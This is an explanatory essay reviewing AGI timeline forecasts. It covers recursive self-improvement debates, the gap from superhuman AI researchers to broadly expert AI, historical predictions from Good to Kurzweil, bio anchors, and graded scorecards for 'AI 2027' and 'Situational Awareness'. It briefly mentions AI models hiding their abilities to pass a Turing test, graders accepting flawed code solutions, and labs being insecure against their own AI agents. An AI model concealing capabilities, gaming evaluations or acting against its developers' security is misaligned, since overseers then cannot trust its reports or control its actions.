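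Naam's main reason is that companies have needed exponentially more resources to maintain the same pace of progress, and ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. Better AI may therefore be necessary just to stop progress from slowing down. He also thinks that impressive gains on AI's usual measures bring sharply diminishing returns in real research. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, had reached a similar conclusion in March. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but does not expect a sudden takeoff.

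Naam also wrote on 27 September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, but less than six weeks later METR published evidence that Anthropic's progress had doubled. He had warned that he could be wrong, that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the debate needed better data.

The new evidence weakens his case without refuting it. While a company is automating its research, progress speeds up because AI takes over more of the work each month. This speedup happens even if the loop is weak, and it ends once AI does all the work. Whether progress keeps accelerating after that depends on how strong the loop is, so a doubling in 2026 is compatible with either outcome.

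### Skills that need outside data

Even a very strong loop might produce AI that is brilliant at AI research and mediocre at running a hospital. METR's assessment, as Tadepalli noted, has no evidence on this. The AI Futures Project's model treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as another milestone of AI research, so faster research brings both dates forward. But people who expect AGI much later usually dispute exactly that step, because they think AI will get stuck there. (Tadepalli finds such an obstacle plausible, but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side.)

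Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes the fullest case that automated AI research would stall before bringing human-level ability in everything else. Reed argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that AI companies lack the material for it to practise most jobs. Programming is an exception because code is the work itself, and the internet is full of it. For most other jobs, there is plenty of writing about the work but hardly any record of people doing it. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. No public archive shows, step by step, how people close a funding round or negotiate with an armed group.

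Researchers often reply that AI will learn to get more from less data. Reed answers that this doesn't help when there is no relevant data. He argues that simulations can't fill the gap either, because some of the information doesn't exist yet. For example, nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until it is on sale. AI would have to work in the economy to become good at most of the jobs in it, which he expects to be slow and expensive.

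Forethought gives the best answer to this. It accepts that today's AI would need millions of examples of every job, and that collecting them could take years or decades. But in its scenario, an SAR first invents a much better learning algorithm. Learning algorithms often work in many fields, even though a model trained with one usually does badly outside its own field. DeepMind's AlphaZero algorithm mastered both chess and Go. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, was made for text but also handles images and sound. With an algorithm as good as a person's, AI would need only as many examples as a person does, and Forethought thinks companies could gather those in a few months.

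Both sides therefore expect AI to need data from outside the data centre, but they disagree about how long collecting it will take. For much office work, Forethought's answer seems more convincing. A thousand copies of a fast learner, each at a different company, could collect forty years of experience in about two weeks, if the companies let them in and let them keep what they learned. But they couldn't find out any sooner whether a five-year business plan worked. Human experts have already seen the results of many such plans, and if Reed is right, most of what they learned was never written down.

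Forethought also expects two data problems to slow down the loop itself. First, AI learned today's techniques from a large body of human tutorials and code, and it will have nothing comparable for the techniques it invents. It might match human researchers at first and then fall behind them again as the methods change. Second, companies have improved their training data by copying the best human work, and beyond that level AI must produce something better from scratch. Forethought argues that these problems would make each step longer, but that the steps would still get shorter over time. If every step in the earlier example took 50% longer, the stronger loop would need 26 months for ten doublings instead of 17.

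Physical work has the slowest feedback of all. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* notes that a company can test a better AI researcher entirely inside a computer, but must test a better robot in the real world. Fast progress in AI research may therefore not carry over to robotics. This hardly affects the date of a TED-AI, which only has to do remote jobs, but it matters for definitions of AGI that include physical work such as plumbing or surgery.

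### Why Patel changed his mind

Dwarkesh Patel argued in late 2025 that progress would be slower, and a year later that superintelligence would arrive by 2030, though he kept much of his original diagnosis. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) observed that AI companies were paying a chain of suppliers for exercises that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that if those companies were close to AI that learns as people do, these exercises would have little point, because the AI could pick up such skills on the job.

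Early in 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. By November he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected it to match the best experts in every field soon after, by 2030 and plausibly in 2027.

Progress in mathematics did the most to persuade Patel, who recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI went from struggling with four-digit sums in 2023 to solving the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026. Critics object that AI solves well-defined problems but doesn't ask deep new questions. Patel thinks this matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because companies need methods that work, not beautiful theories. He says much of the progress in AI comes from persistently trying many things and combining ideas from neighbouring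 fields. For example, attention, the main ingredient of the transformer, was known before the 2017 transformer paper, and his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

This is a good argument for an early SAR, but it gives much less support for the step to a TED-AI. For that step, Patel relies on a second argument. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he concedes that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but "can't be my video editor". GPT-6 is uneven, as GPT-3 was, but it does nearly everything much better. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between those two models, and thinks AI would then be general in the way people are.

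That progress took about six years, though, and depended on enormous increases in training computation and on data from human experts and users. Automated researchers could speed up progress in algorithms far more easily than they could increase computation or gather such data. Patel responds to the concern about data with a study he ran with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2026 than better model designs did. The data had improved mostly through better filtering and artificial text, neither of which requires AI researchers to have expertise in other fields. But the study covered only pretraining. For later stages of training, OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as examples, according to Forethought.

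Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that most of the work of making AGI is turning vague goals into measurements that AI can't cheat. Patel replied that good general measurements already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. GPT-6 Astra's success at new games partly supports him, but the model could not build on its notes from one task to the next, as a new employee would have to.

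Reed doubts that researchers confined to a data centre could tell which learning algorithm was best without a wide range of real problems to test the candidates on. He cites a test of programming ability on which project maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. If scores mislead in programming, where checking is easy, they could be far more misleading in management or diplomacy. METR's finding that AI was still bad at designing useful tests also supports Reed and Wu, although newer models were getting better at this.

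### From a speedup to a date

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) notes that the strongest sceptical arguments concern the speed and scale of the coming changes, not their direction. For a forecaster, most of these arguments imply a delay between the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).

*AI 2027* calculates its gaps, as a comment on the newsletter Interconnects sums up, by applying AI's speedup to the time that people would need alone. The sceptics' objections add a second term, for work that no amount of research can hurry:

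gap = (years people would need) / (speedup) + (years of waiting for real-world data)

Suppose that two forecasters both expect an SAR at the end of 2027, and that people alone would need ten more years to get from there to a TED-AI. Their dates for the TED-AI could still be very far apart:

| Average speedup of research | No waiting for outside data | Seven years of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 20x | Mid-2028 | Mid-2035 |
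| 3x | Spring 2031 | Spring 2038 |

The AI Futures Project is near the top left. The November forecasts of Lifland and colleagues imply that the gap could easily be months. Davidson's range for the speedup from automated research without an explosion goes up to 3x. The long wait is closer to Reed's view, though he doesn't say how many years.

A debate between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, shows the same split. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil says that their main disagreement is about the loop. He gives a 10–20% chance that AI will set off an explosion within three years using roughly fixed computing power and data, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and expects weaknesses such as AI's need for so much data to "melt away relatively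 quickly" afterwards. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. (That may be a harder standard than a TED-AI, since full automation could include physical work.)

Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different, yet their dates are more than a decade apart. Medians exaggerate this kind of disagreement. Suppose an explosion would bring a TED-AI by the end of 2029, and that without one, a TED-AI is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2030 to 2049. Someone who gives the explosion a 55% chance has a median before the end of 2029. At 45% the median moves to late 2031, and at 15% to early 2038.

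## How did predictions of human-level AI made before 2021 fare?

The idea that AI could rapidly improve itself is nearly as old as the field, and so are attempts to predict when this would happen. In 1959 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if anybody built one within a century, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989.

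*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, traced many predictions of human-level AI to their original sources. Some of the best-known ones look different in context.

### The famous predictions

| Forecaster | Made in | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | 1967 | 30 years late |
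| Simon | 1960, again in 1965 | Machines able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years | 1980 or 1985 | Failed |
| Good | 1962 | Intelligence explosion | 1978 | Failed |
| Good | 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" this century is "more probable than not" | 2000 | Failed |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | "Within a generation", the problem of AI will be "substantially solved" | 1990s | Failed |
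| Minsky (disputed) | 1970 | Average human intelligence in three to eight years | 1978 | Failed |
| Good | 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years | 2004 | Failed |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Brain-level computing power in a supercomputer before 2010 and a $1,000 computer by 2030 | 2010 and 2030 | Hardware came early, human-level AI didn't |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years | 2023 | Failed, but his outer limit is 2030 |

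Simon, who later won a Nobel Prize in economics, added that people would keep a comparative advantage in some work, such as driving earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. But comparative advantage only determines who does which job. Even if machines could do everything, it might still make economic sense to leave people the jobs where the machines' lead was smallest. Simon's remark therefore doesn't weaken his claim about what machines would be capable of, which was wrong.

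Many early researchers thought that chess depended on the same principles as all other intelligent behaviour, and that a program that mastered it would therefore be close to general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it could do nothing except play chess. People who expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to soon become good at everything are making a related assumption, though AI research is a much broader skill than chess.

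In Good's staged 1962 forecast, the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine like a human baby would cost many times more, and one like the baby Newton only slightly more again. He put the cost at about $500 million, within a factor of ten either way. He gave no measurements of how far away the lizard stage was. Between 1962 and 1970, his predicted date slipped from 1978 to about 1994, or two years for every year that passed, which is too fast for the slippage to be harmless.

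The most quoted prediction may have been invented. In November 1970, *Life* magazine reported that Minsky expected a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal, which Muehlhauser could not find. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with the reporter, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky's own sentence from 1967 is safer to cite, though that prediction also failed.

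Moravec, a roboticist, based his forecast on a measured trend, the falling price of computation. He estimated that the brain does the equivalent of ten trillion operations a second and calculated when computers would match that speed. Graphics cards costing less than $1,000 passed it around 2017, well ahead of his schedule, but nobody had software that could run human-level AI on them. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, also relied mainly on progress in hardware. He wrote that he would "be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030", and the 2030 limit could still prove correct.

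### Was the field always overconfident?

Muehlhauser dates the peak of AI hype to 1956–1973, after which few experts discussed human-level AI as something they might see soon. The collection of forecasts he examined includes only three made between 1971 and 1992. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the peak of that boom, to warn colleagues about the possible consequences of overselling.

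Even during the peak, not everyone was optimistic. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long attack on the methods of the time. Muehlhauser expected to find it weak but judged it largely correct. John McCarthy, who helped found the field, said in 1977 that it needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that this would take five to 500 years.

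A 1972 survey gives a better idea of ordinary opinion. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. The median answer was therefore between 1992 and 2022. This was too early by most definitions, though by much less than the famous predictions, and the 42% who expected a longer wait were correct.

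### Ninety-five predictions

The claim that human-level AI is always 20 years away owes much to *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). The paper used a database of 257 predictions about AI, collected by researchers at the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the risks of AI. Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year with a 50% chance, or the median answer of a survey. If a forecaster gave a date only for superintelligence or for something slightly below human level, he used it unchanged. This makes the dates comparable on a graph, but it mixes milestones that can be years apart. It also gives a survey of 67 people the same weight as one person's guess.

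The results looked bad for the experts:

- 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, and so were 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39%).
- The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern.
- Gaps of fifty years between experts were common.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The theory did badly, as only 12 of 55 predictions put AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

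Four years later the comparison between experts and non-experts collapsed. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reported that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The column they had apparently used recorded how a forecaster reached a date, and "expert authority" was one of the possible answers. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups. The *Life* reporter who published the disputed Minsky quotation counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that it was a mistake, and Armstrong supplied new figures:

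| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differed, although the data are sparse. AGI researchers were the most optimistic, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. Every group except the last favored dates about 20 years away.

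AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* found that older and newer predictions looked fairly similar, apart from the very oldest, which is weak evidence that forecasters weren't responding much to developments in the field. The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser sorted 65 of the individual forecasts and found that 18 came from a close-knit group of 1990s futurists and 23 from one set of interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Forecasts from ordinary machine-learning researchers might have shown a different pattern.

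Predictions in the 20-year cluster that were made around 2010 may turn out to be right, even though decades of earlier ones were wrong. A prediction of 16 to 25 years made in 2010 points to 2026–2035, which is when many forecasters now expect AGI.

### Predictions that fall due by 2030

In 2011 Shane Legg, one of the people Kruel interviewed, gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. His median has stayed at 2028 since then, whereas Good's median moved by 16 years over an eight-year period.

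In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, the date Kurzweil had predicted. The money would go to a charity linked to the winner. Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet that no computer would pass by then. He argued that human intelligence depends on having a body and life experience, so a judge would be able to tell a machine from a person.

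The test is much harder than most that carry Turing's name. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives these rules:

1. Three judges each chat by text for two hours with a computer and with each of three people, which makes 24 hours of interviews.
2. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human.
3. Each judge also ranks all four from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

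The third rule is strict. If judges could not tell the computer from the people, their rankings would be random, and the computer would pass this part only somewhat more than half the time. A session has at least three such trials, and the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. If it had to pass all of them, a perfect imitation would usually fail.

AI has passed easier versions of the Turing test. Popular AI's *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (2026) describes a study published in May 2026, in which judges compared a person and an AI and picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. They picked a second model 56% of the time, according to Bradley's *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* (2026). GPT-4.5 was over a year old when the study was published. But the conversations were far shorter than two hours, and GPT-4.5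 did so well only when told to play a particular kind of ordinary person. An AI that answered every question brilliantly would fail, so the test partly measures how well an AI hides what it can do.

The bet is still open. Forecasters answering Barnett's question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) on Metaculus have given Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning, and traders in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, a market on Manifold, have given him 60%. Both figures change over time. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) recounts that Kurzweil rejected a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which had supposedly passed the test that year, and that he expected a long run of dubious claims before a real success.

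If Kurzweil wins his bet, he will still have been partly wrong about how machines would get there. He expected the breakthrough to come from reverse-engineering the human brain, but GPT-4.5 learned mostly from text.

### Biological anchors

The most influential forecast of the early 2020s also started from the brain. Ajeya Cotra, whose estimate of research uplift at Anthropic came six years later, wrote it in 2020 for Open Philanthropy. It predicted "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains the method, which in outline is:

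1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI of that size with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so Cotra averaged several guesses, or "anchors". One of the highest was all the computation done by animal brains during evolution.
3. Reduce the requirement each year as algorithms improve.
4. Find the year in which somebody could afford what remains, given the price of chips and growth in spending.

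Cotra's model gave a median of 2052 and an 8% chance by 2030, according to Epoch AI's comparison of forecasting models. By 2022 she had moved her personal median to about 2040 and her chance by 2030 to 15%, as reported in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. Part of the change came from lowering her threshold to the automation of AI research, because she now thought everything else would follow soon after. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At her assumed rate of one doubling every two and a half years, that error alone equaled about eight years of hardware progress.

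The largest error, which came to light later, was a serious underestimate of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra predicted growth in spending and chip performance fairly well but assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the true figure for leading AI models was about 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. She used a lower figure because she suspected that progress on harder problems would be slower.

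Suppose, as Astral Codex Ten does, that the distance to be covered was about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. The time needed is 12 divided by the logarithm of yearly growth:

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to cover the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's figures | 3.6x | 22 years |
| Only algorithms corrected | 8.3x | 13 years |
| All figures corrected | 10.7x | 12 years |

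The corrected figures, counted from 2020, end around 2032. (Cotra's own median was later than 2042 partly because she expected spending growth to slow.) When John Crox put the newer data into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which also allows for AI speeding up research, he got 2030.

Astral Codex Ten mostly defends the method, arguing that one bad input explains most of the error. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that people can't get good numbers by averaging guesses about something they don't understand. Five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two tend to give an answer within a factor of five, but one meaningless guess can ruin the whole estimate. The evolution anchor's estimate, for example, turned out to be based almost entirely on roundworms. The reply sides with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had argued in 2021 that the report's dates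 were too late and its method hopeless.

Dropping the strangest of Cotra's anchors, such as the one involving roundworms, barely changes her median. A more damaging criticism, from David Schneider-Joseph, appeared in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. He noticed that Cotra judged how far AI methods lagged behind the brain partly by comparing kidneys with dialysis machines and leaves with solar panels. Those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, whatever AI could do by then. The first *AI 2027* model had a similar fault, since its most likely date hardly depended on how capable AI already was.

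Still, an error in the distance matters much less than an error in the growth rate. A tenfold error moves the date by about two years at Cotra's rate of growth and by one year at the real rate. Her confidence was a bigger problem, because the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. This was partly because it treated uncertain growth rates as fixed numbers.

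### What a missed deadline shows about the next one

The record of AGI predictions is biased toward failures. Until AGI arrives, no predicted date can come true and every missed deadline adds a failure, so the record would consist entirely of failures even if most forecasters had been sensible. Wired complained in 2002 of the opposite bias, that people tend to remember only the predictions that came true. The AGI record also leaves out the many researchers who thought AGI was far off and saw no reason to publish a date.

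A forecaster's poor record is a reason to give their date little weight, but not a reason to expect AGI later. Someone who says "20 years" whatever the evidence gives no information about whether it will come sooner or later than that. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about Cotra's report. Critics often took the report's uncertainty as permission to assume that nothing dramatic would happen soon, when the report's error was to expect progress to be too slow.

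Pessimists made predictions too. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that computers could not translate languages well because translation needs intuition. Others claimed to prove that machine intelligence was impossible. One model in Epoch AI's comparison, based on past research insights, has a median date for transformative AI after the year 3000. That median can't be proven wrong yet, but the model gave only a 4% chance of transformative AI by 2030, which looks very low after the events of 2026.

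The older forecasts differ from current ones mainly in what forecasters measured. Simon and Minsky measured nothing. Moravec and Cotra measured computing power and got much of that right, but they had to guess how much a mind requires. Forecasters now extend trends in the work AI does, such as the length of the tasks it completes. They still have to guess how far these trends must continue to reach human-level AI, but the gap they are guessing about is much smaller.

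Forecasters who name near dates also find out sooner when they are wrong. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts judge badly when they get no feedback, and a forecaster who names a date 20 years away may have retired before it comes. Someone who predicts automated AI research in 2027 will know within about a year whether they were right.

None of this helps if the remaining steps need a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish grind, steady work that managers can schedule reasonably well, from insight, which nobody can schedule. Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, which in 2012 had been open for more than 150 years. They saw no good way to estimate when a proof would come. AI helped to produce one in November 2026.

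## How well have the dated scenarios of 2021 to 2025 held up?

*What 2026 looks like* (2021), *Situational Awareness* (2024) and *AI 2027* (2025) all make dated predictions detailed enough to check year by year. Several people have graded them, including the forecasters themselves. All three did well on the development of AI and worse on politics and public reaction.

### *What 2026 looks like*

An outside grader picked 35 predictions out of the 2022, 2023 and 2024 chapters of Daniel Kokotajlo's story. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) gives these results:

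| Chapter | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The totals here are the sums of the rows. The published ones are slightly off, as a commenter noticed.)

The share of predictions that were completely right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. Some decline is normal, since each year of a scenario builds on the one before. The grader spent only about an hour scoring the predictions, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland.

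A year later, Clara Collier of the magazine Asterisk went through the whole story with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). The table combines that piece with the outside grading and a short list of misses from Astral Codex Ten.

| Year in the story | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Revenue covers training costs within about a year | Right |
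| 2024 | Excitement fades as chatbots run out of new users | Wrong |
| 2024 | The chip shortage eases as new factories open | Wrong, the shortage got worse |
| 2024 | The United States restricts chip exports to China | Happened in late 2022 |
| 2024–2026 | AI propaganda spreads, and political groups split into separate internets | Mostly wrong |
| 2025 | AI improves by working longer on each answer, with several AIs dividing up the work, more than by getting bigger | Right |
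| 2025 | AI plays Diplomacy as well as experts | Happened in 2022, if opponents didn't know they were playing an AI |
| 2025 | Agents come from training on games | Agents came, but companies trained them on coding, mathematics and web research |
| 2026 | AI assistants become useful | Right |

Kokotajlo's predictions about export controls and the game Diplomacy missed only because both developments came sooner than he expected. He was also too cautious about chatbots. He predicted hundreds of millions of regular users by 2026, and OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users that September. The developments he expected too soon mostly depended on other people building factories or running propaganda campaigns. He admitted to Collier that he had basically been wrong about propaganda, but said outsiders would struggle to detect a subtle campaign.

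Grading a scenario takes more judgement than grading a yes-or-no forecast. Kokotajlo predicted that nobody would have substantially bigger models in 2024. The outside grader listed this among Kokotajlo's most impressive predictions, but Collier counted it as a miss because some companies trained bigger models.

### *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner's main claim in *Situational Awareness*, that AI could do an AI researcher's work by 2027, is still open. The essay also has figures for 2026. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), by the maintainer of a website that tracks the essay, graded eight of its claims in mid-2026. It rated three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge.

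Aschenbrenner expected training computation to grow by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2x, and better algorithms to add another half an order of magnitude a year. The scorecard's "on track" grade for this forecast relies on a June 2025 audit, which found the pace "roughly supported", with individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the predicted trend. That gap equals a year's growth in training computation, so the audit could not have detected a delay of several months.

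Aschenbrenner underestimated spending. His chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* put worldwide investment in AI at about $500 billion for 2026. Fortune's figures from October add up to about $740 billion of planned capital spending that year at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone, though not all of it is for AI.

Revenue looked like Leopold Aschenbrenner's worst miss. He suggested that a large technology company could be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do* (2026), an evaluation by Jamie Harris for which the AI model Claude did most of the analysis, put the best figure in March at $60 billion. One reader replied that being off by less than a factor of two didn't seem so bad.

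Aschenbrenner's revenue trend has held up better than the date he took from it. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $2 billion in February 2024 and was doubling about every six months. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion after log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 doublings, or 34 months, in December 2026. For August 2026, the trend gives 2 × 2⁵ = $64 billion. Fortune reported that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. So the trend was almost exactly right for the leading AI developer, although he had companies like Google or Microsoft in mind.

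He also predicted that AI would outperform college graduates across knowledge work by 2025 or 2026. The scorecard's maintainer marked this as on track because of benchmark results, such as GPT-5.4's 83% on GDPval, a set of office tasks. That evidence is fairly weak, because OpenAI's own agents still often failed at research tasks of a few hours. A more specific success was to ask, in June 2024, what AI could do if it spent millions of tokens (pieces of words) thinking about a problem, three months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach calls Aschenbrenner's method of adding up orders of magnitude "unusually well calibrated".

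The claim graded as wrong was that open models, which anyone can download, would fade as the leading companies kept their algorithms secret. By mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were three to six months behind the leaders. A commenter objected that this was still far behind, and that investors clearly believed the leaders had a lasting advantage. The maintainer conceded that the leaders could keep an advantage without open models fading, and promised to reopen the question if the gap exceeded 18 months for two generations in a row. The gap matters because Aschenbrenner advised locking down AI secrets to keep the technology from rivals, and secrecy only delays rivals if they can download something similar a few months later.

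Harris' readers also disputed whether the arms race central to the essay, between the United States and China, had begun. One saw no sign of it, because Chinese companies mostly copied American models and had no competitive chip. Another thought those companies had become more competitive since 2024, but that their funding was tiny compared with America's and the Chinese government was even delaying imports of Nvidia chips.

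The two scorecards are not independent, because the later one used the earlier one as evidence and Claude did much of the research for both. The maintainer also warns that concrete claims are the easiest to grade. This favours Aschenbrenner's numbers for chips and money over his claims about strategy, though the strategy claims may matter more.

### How the pace of *AI 2027* is measured

Kokotajlo and his co-authors planned from the start to grade *AI 2027*. Their method is to write a detailed story, wait, check whether events are roughly following it, and then speed up or slow down the rest of the story to match. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) used this method in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* to assess the chapters about 2025. They estimated a pace multiplier for each numerical prediction, where 1x means on schedule. If the story takes four months to reach some level and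 the world takes five, the multiplier is 4/5, or 0.8x.

| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Central path of the forecasting model | 1.04x that pace |
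| Time horizon at 80% success | Path on the faulty published graph | 0.66x that pace |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace |
| AI's speedup of research | Modest by the end of 2025 | Far behind |

The largest single training run may have been the exception on computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo were very unsure, but their best guess was that no leading company had used substantially more compute in a training run than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. If they were right, the largest run hardly grew in a year when Aschenbrenner expected it to triple.

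*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates that overall progress ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, with a range of 58–66% depending on the method. A plain average of all 15 predictions would have given 75%, and the median was 84%. But a footnote explains that seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the paper averages the categories instead. That choice is reasonable, and it lowered the forecasters' grade for their own scenario.

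Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative predictions in *AI 2027* to be on pace. For example, AI personal assistants did struggle to find users. But the leading American companies were at most two months apart, whereas in the story the leader is three to nine months ahead. The story also predicts no further incidents in 2025 as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, and Lifland and Kokotajlo named a possible counterexample, the "MechaHitler" episode with xAI's chatbot Grok. They admitted that the prediction that companies would train models to follow a written specification was "an easy one", since companies were already doing this when *AI 2027* came out.

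### From pace to dates

Dividing the months a stage takes in the scenario by the pace gives the months it would take at that pace, counted from April 2025. At a pace of 75%, a stage that the scenario reaches after 20 months, in December 2026, would arrive after 20 / 0.75 ≈ 27 months, in July 2027.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project revised the pace to roughly 70–90% and wrote that 75% would mean an Automated Coder (AC) in mid-2027. Kokotajlo added that 60% would mean early 2028. Dividing 20 months by 0.6 gives 33 months, or January 2028, so both published dates fit an AC that arrives about 20 months into the story. That is three months before the story's superhuman coder, the harder of the two milestones. The same division gives dates for the later stages:

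| Stage | In the story | At 65% | At 75% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC (implied) | December 2026 | November 2027 | July 2027 | February 2027 |
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2028 | November 2027 | June 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | November 2028 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | May 2029 | November 2028 | April 2028 |

These dates assume a constant pace. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in chips and staff to slow, so they pushed back their own 65% estimate of when AI would go from full coding automation to superintelligence, changing it from "late 2027 to mid-2029" to "mid-2028 to mid-2030".

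Some of the rise from 65% came from new data, which had already brought the estimate to about 75% by July. For the August grading, the group also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. It had missed its SWE-bench target but mostly met its computing targets, so it is unclear whether dropping both sets raised or lowered the score.

The chapter on mid-2026 was less accurate than the earlier ones. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes getting chips a top priority. The AI Futures Project saw no sign of this, though some smaller details held up. Chinese models were about four months behind by one measure, compared with six in the story, and the predicted 12% share of the world's AI computing power still seemed reasonable. The story also gives the leading company good protection against criminal gangs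 and disgruntled employees. The forecasters doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI was that well protected, since neither was secure against its own AI agents.

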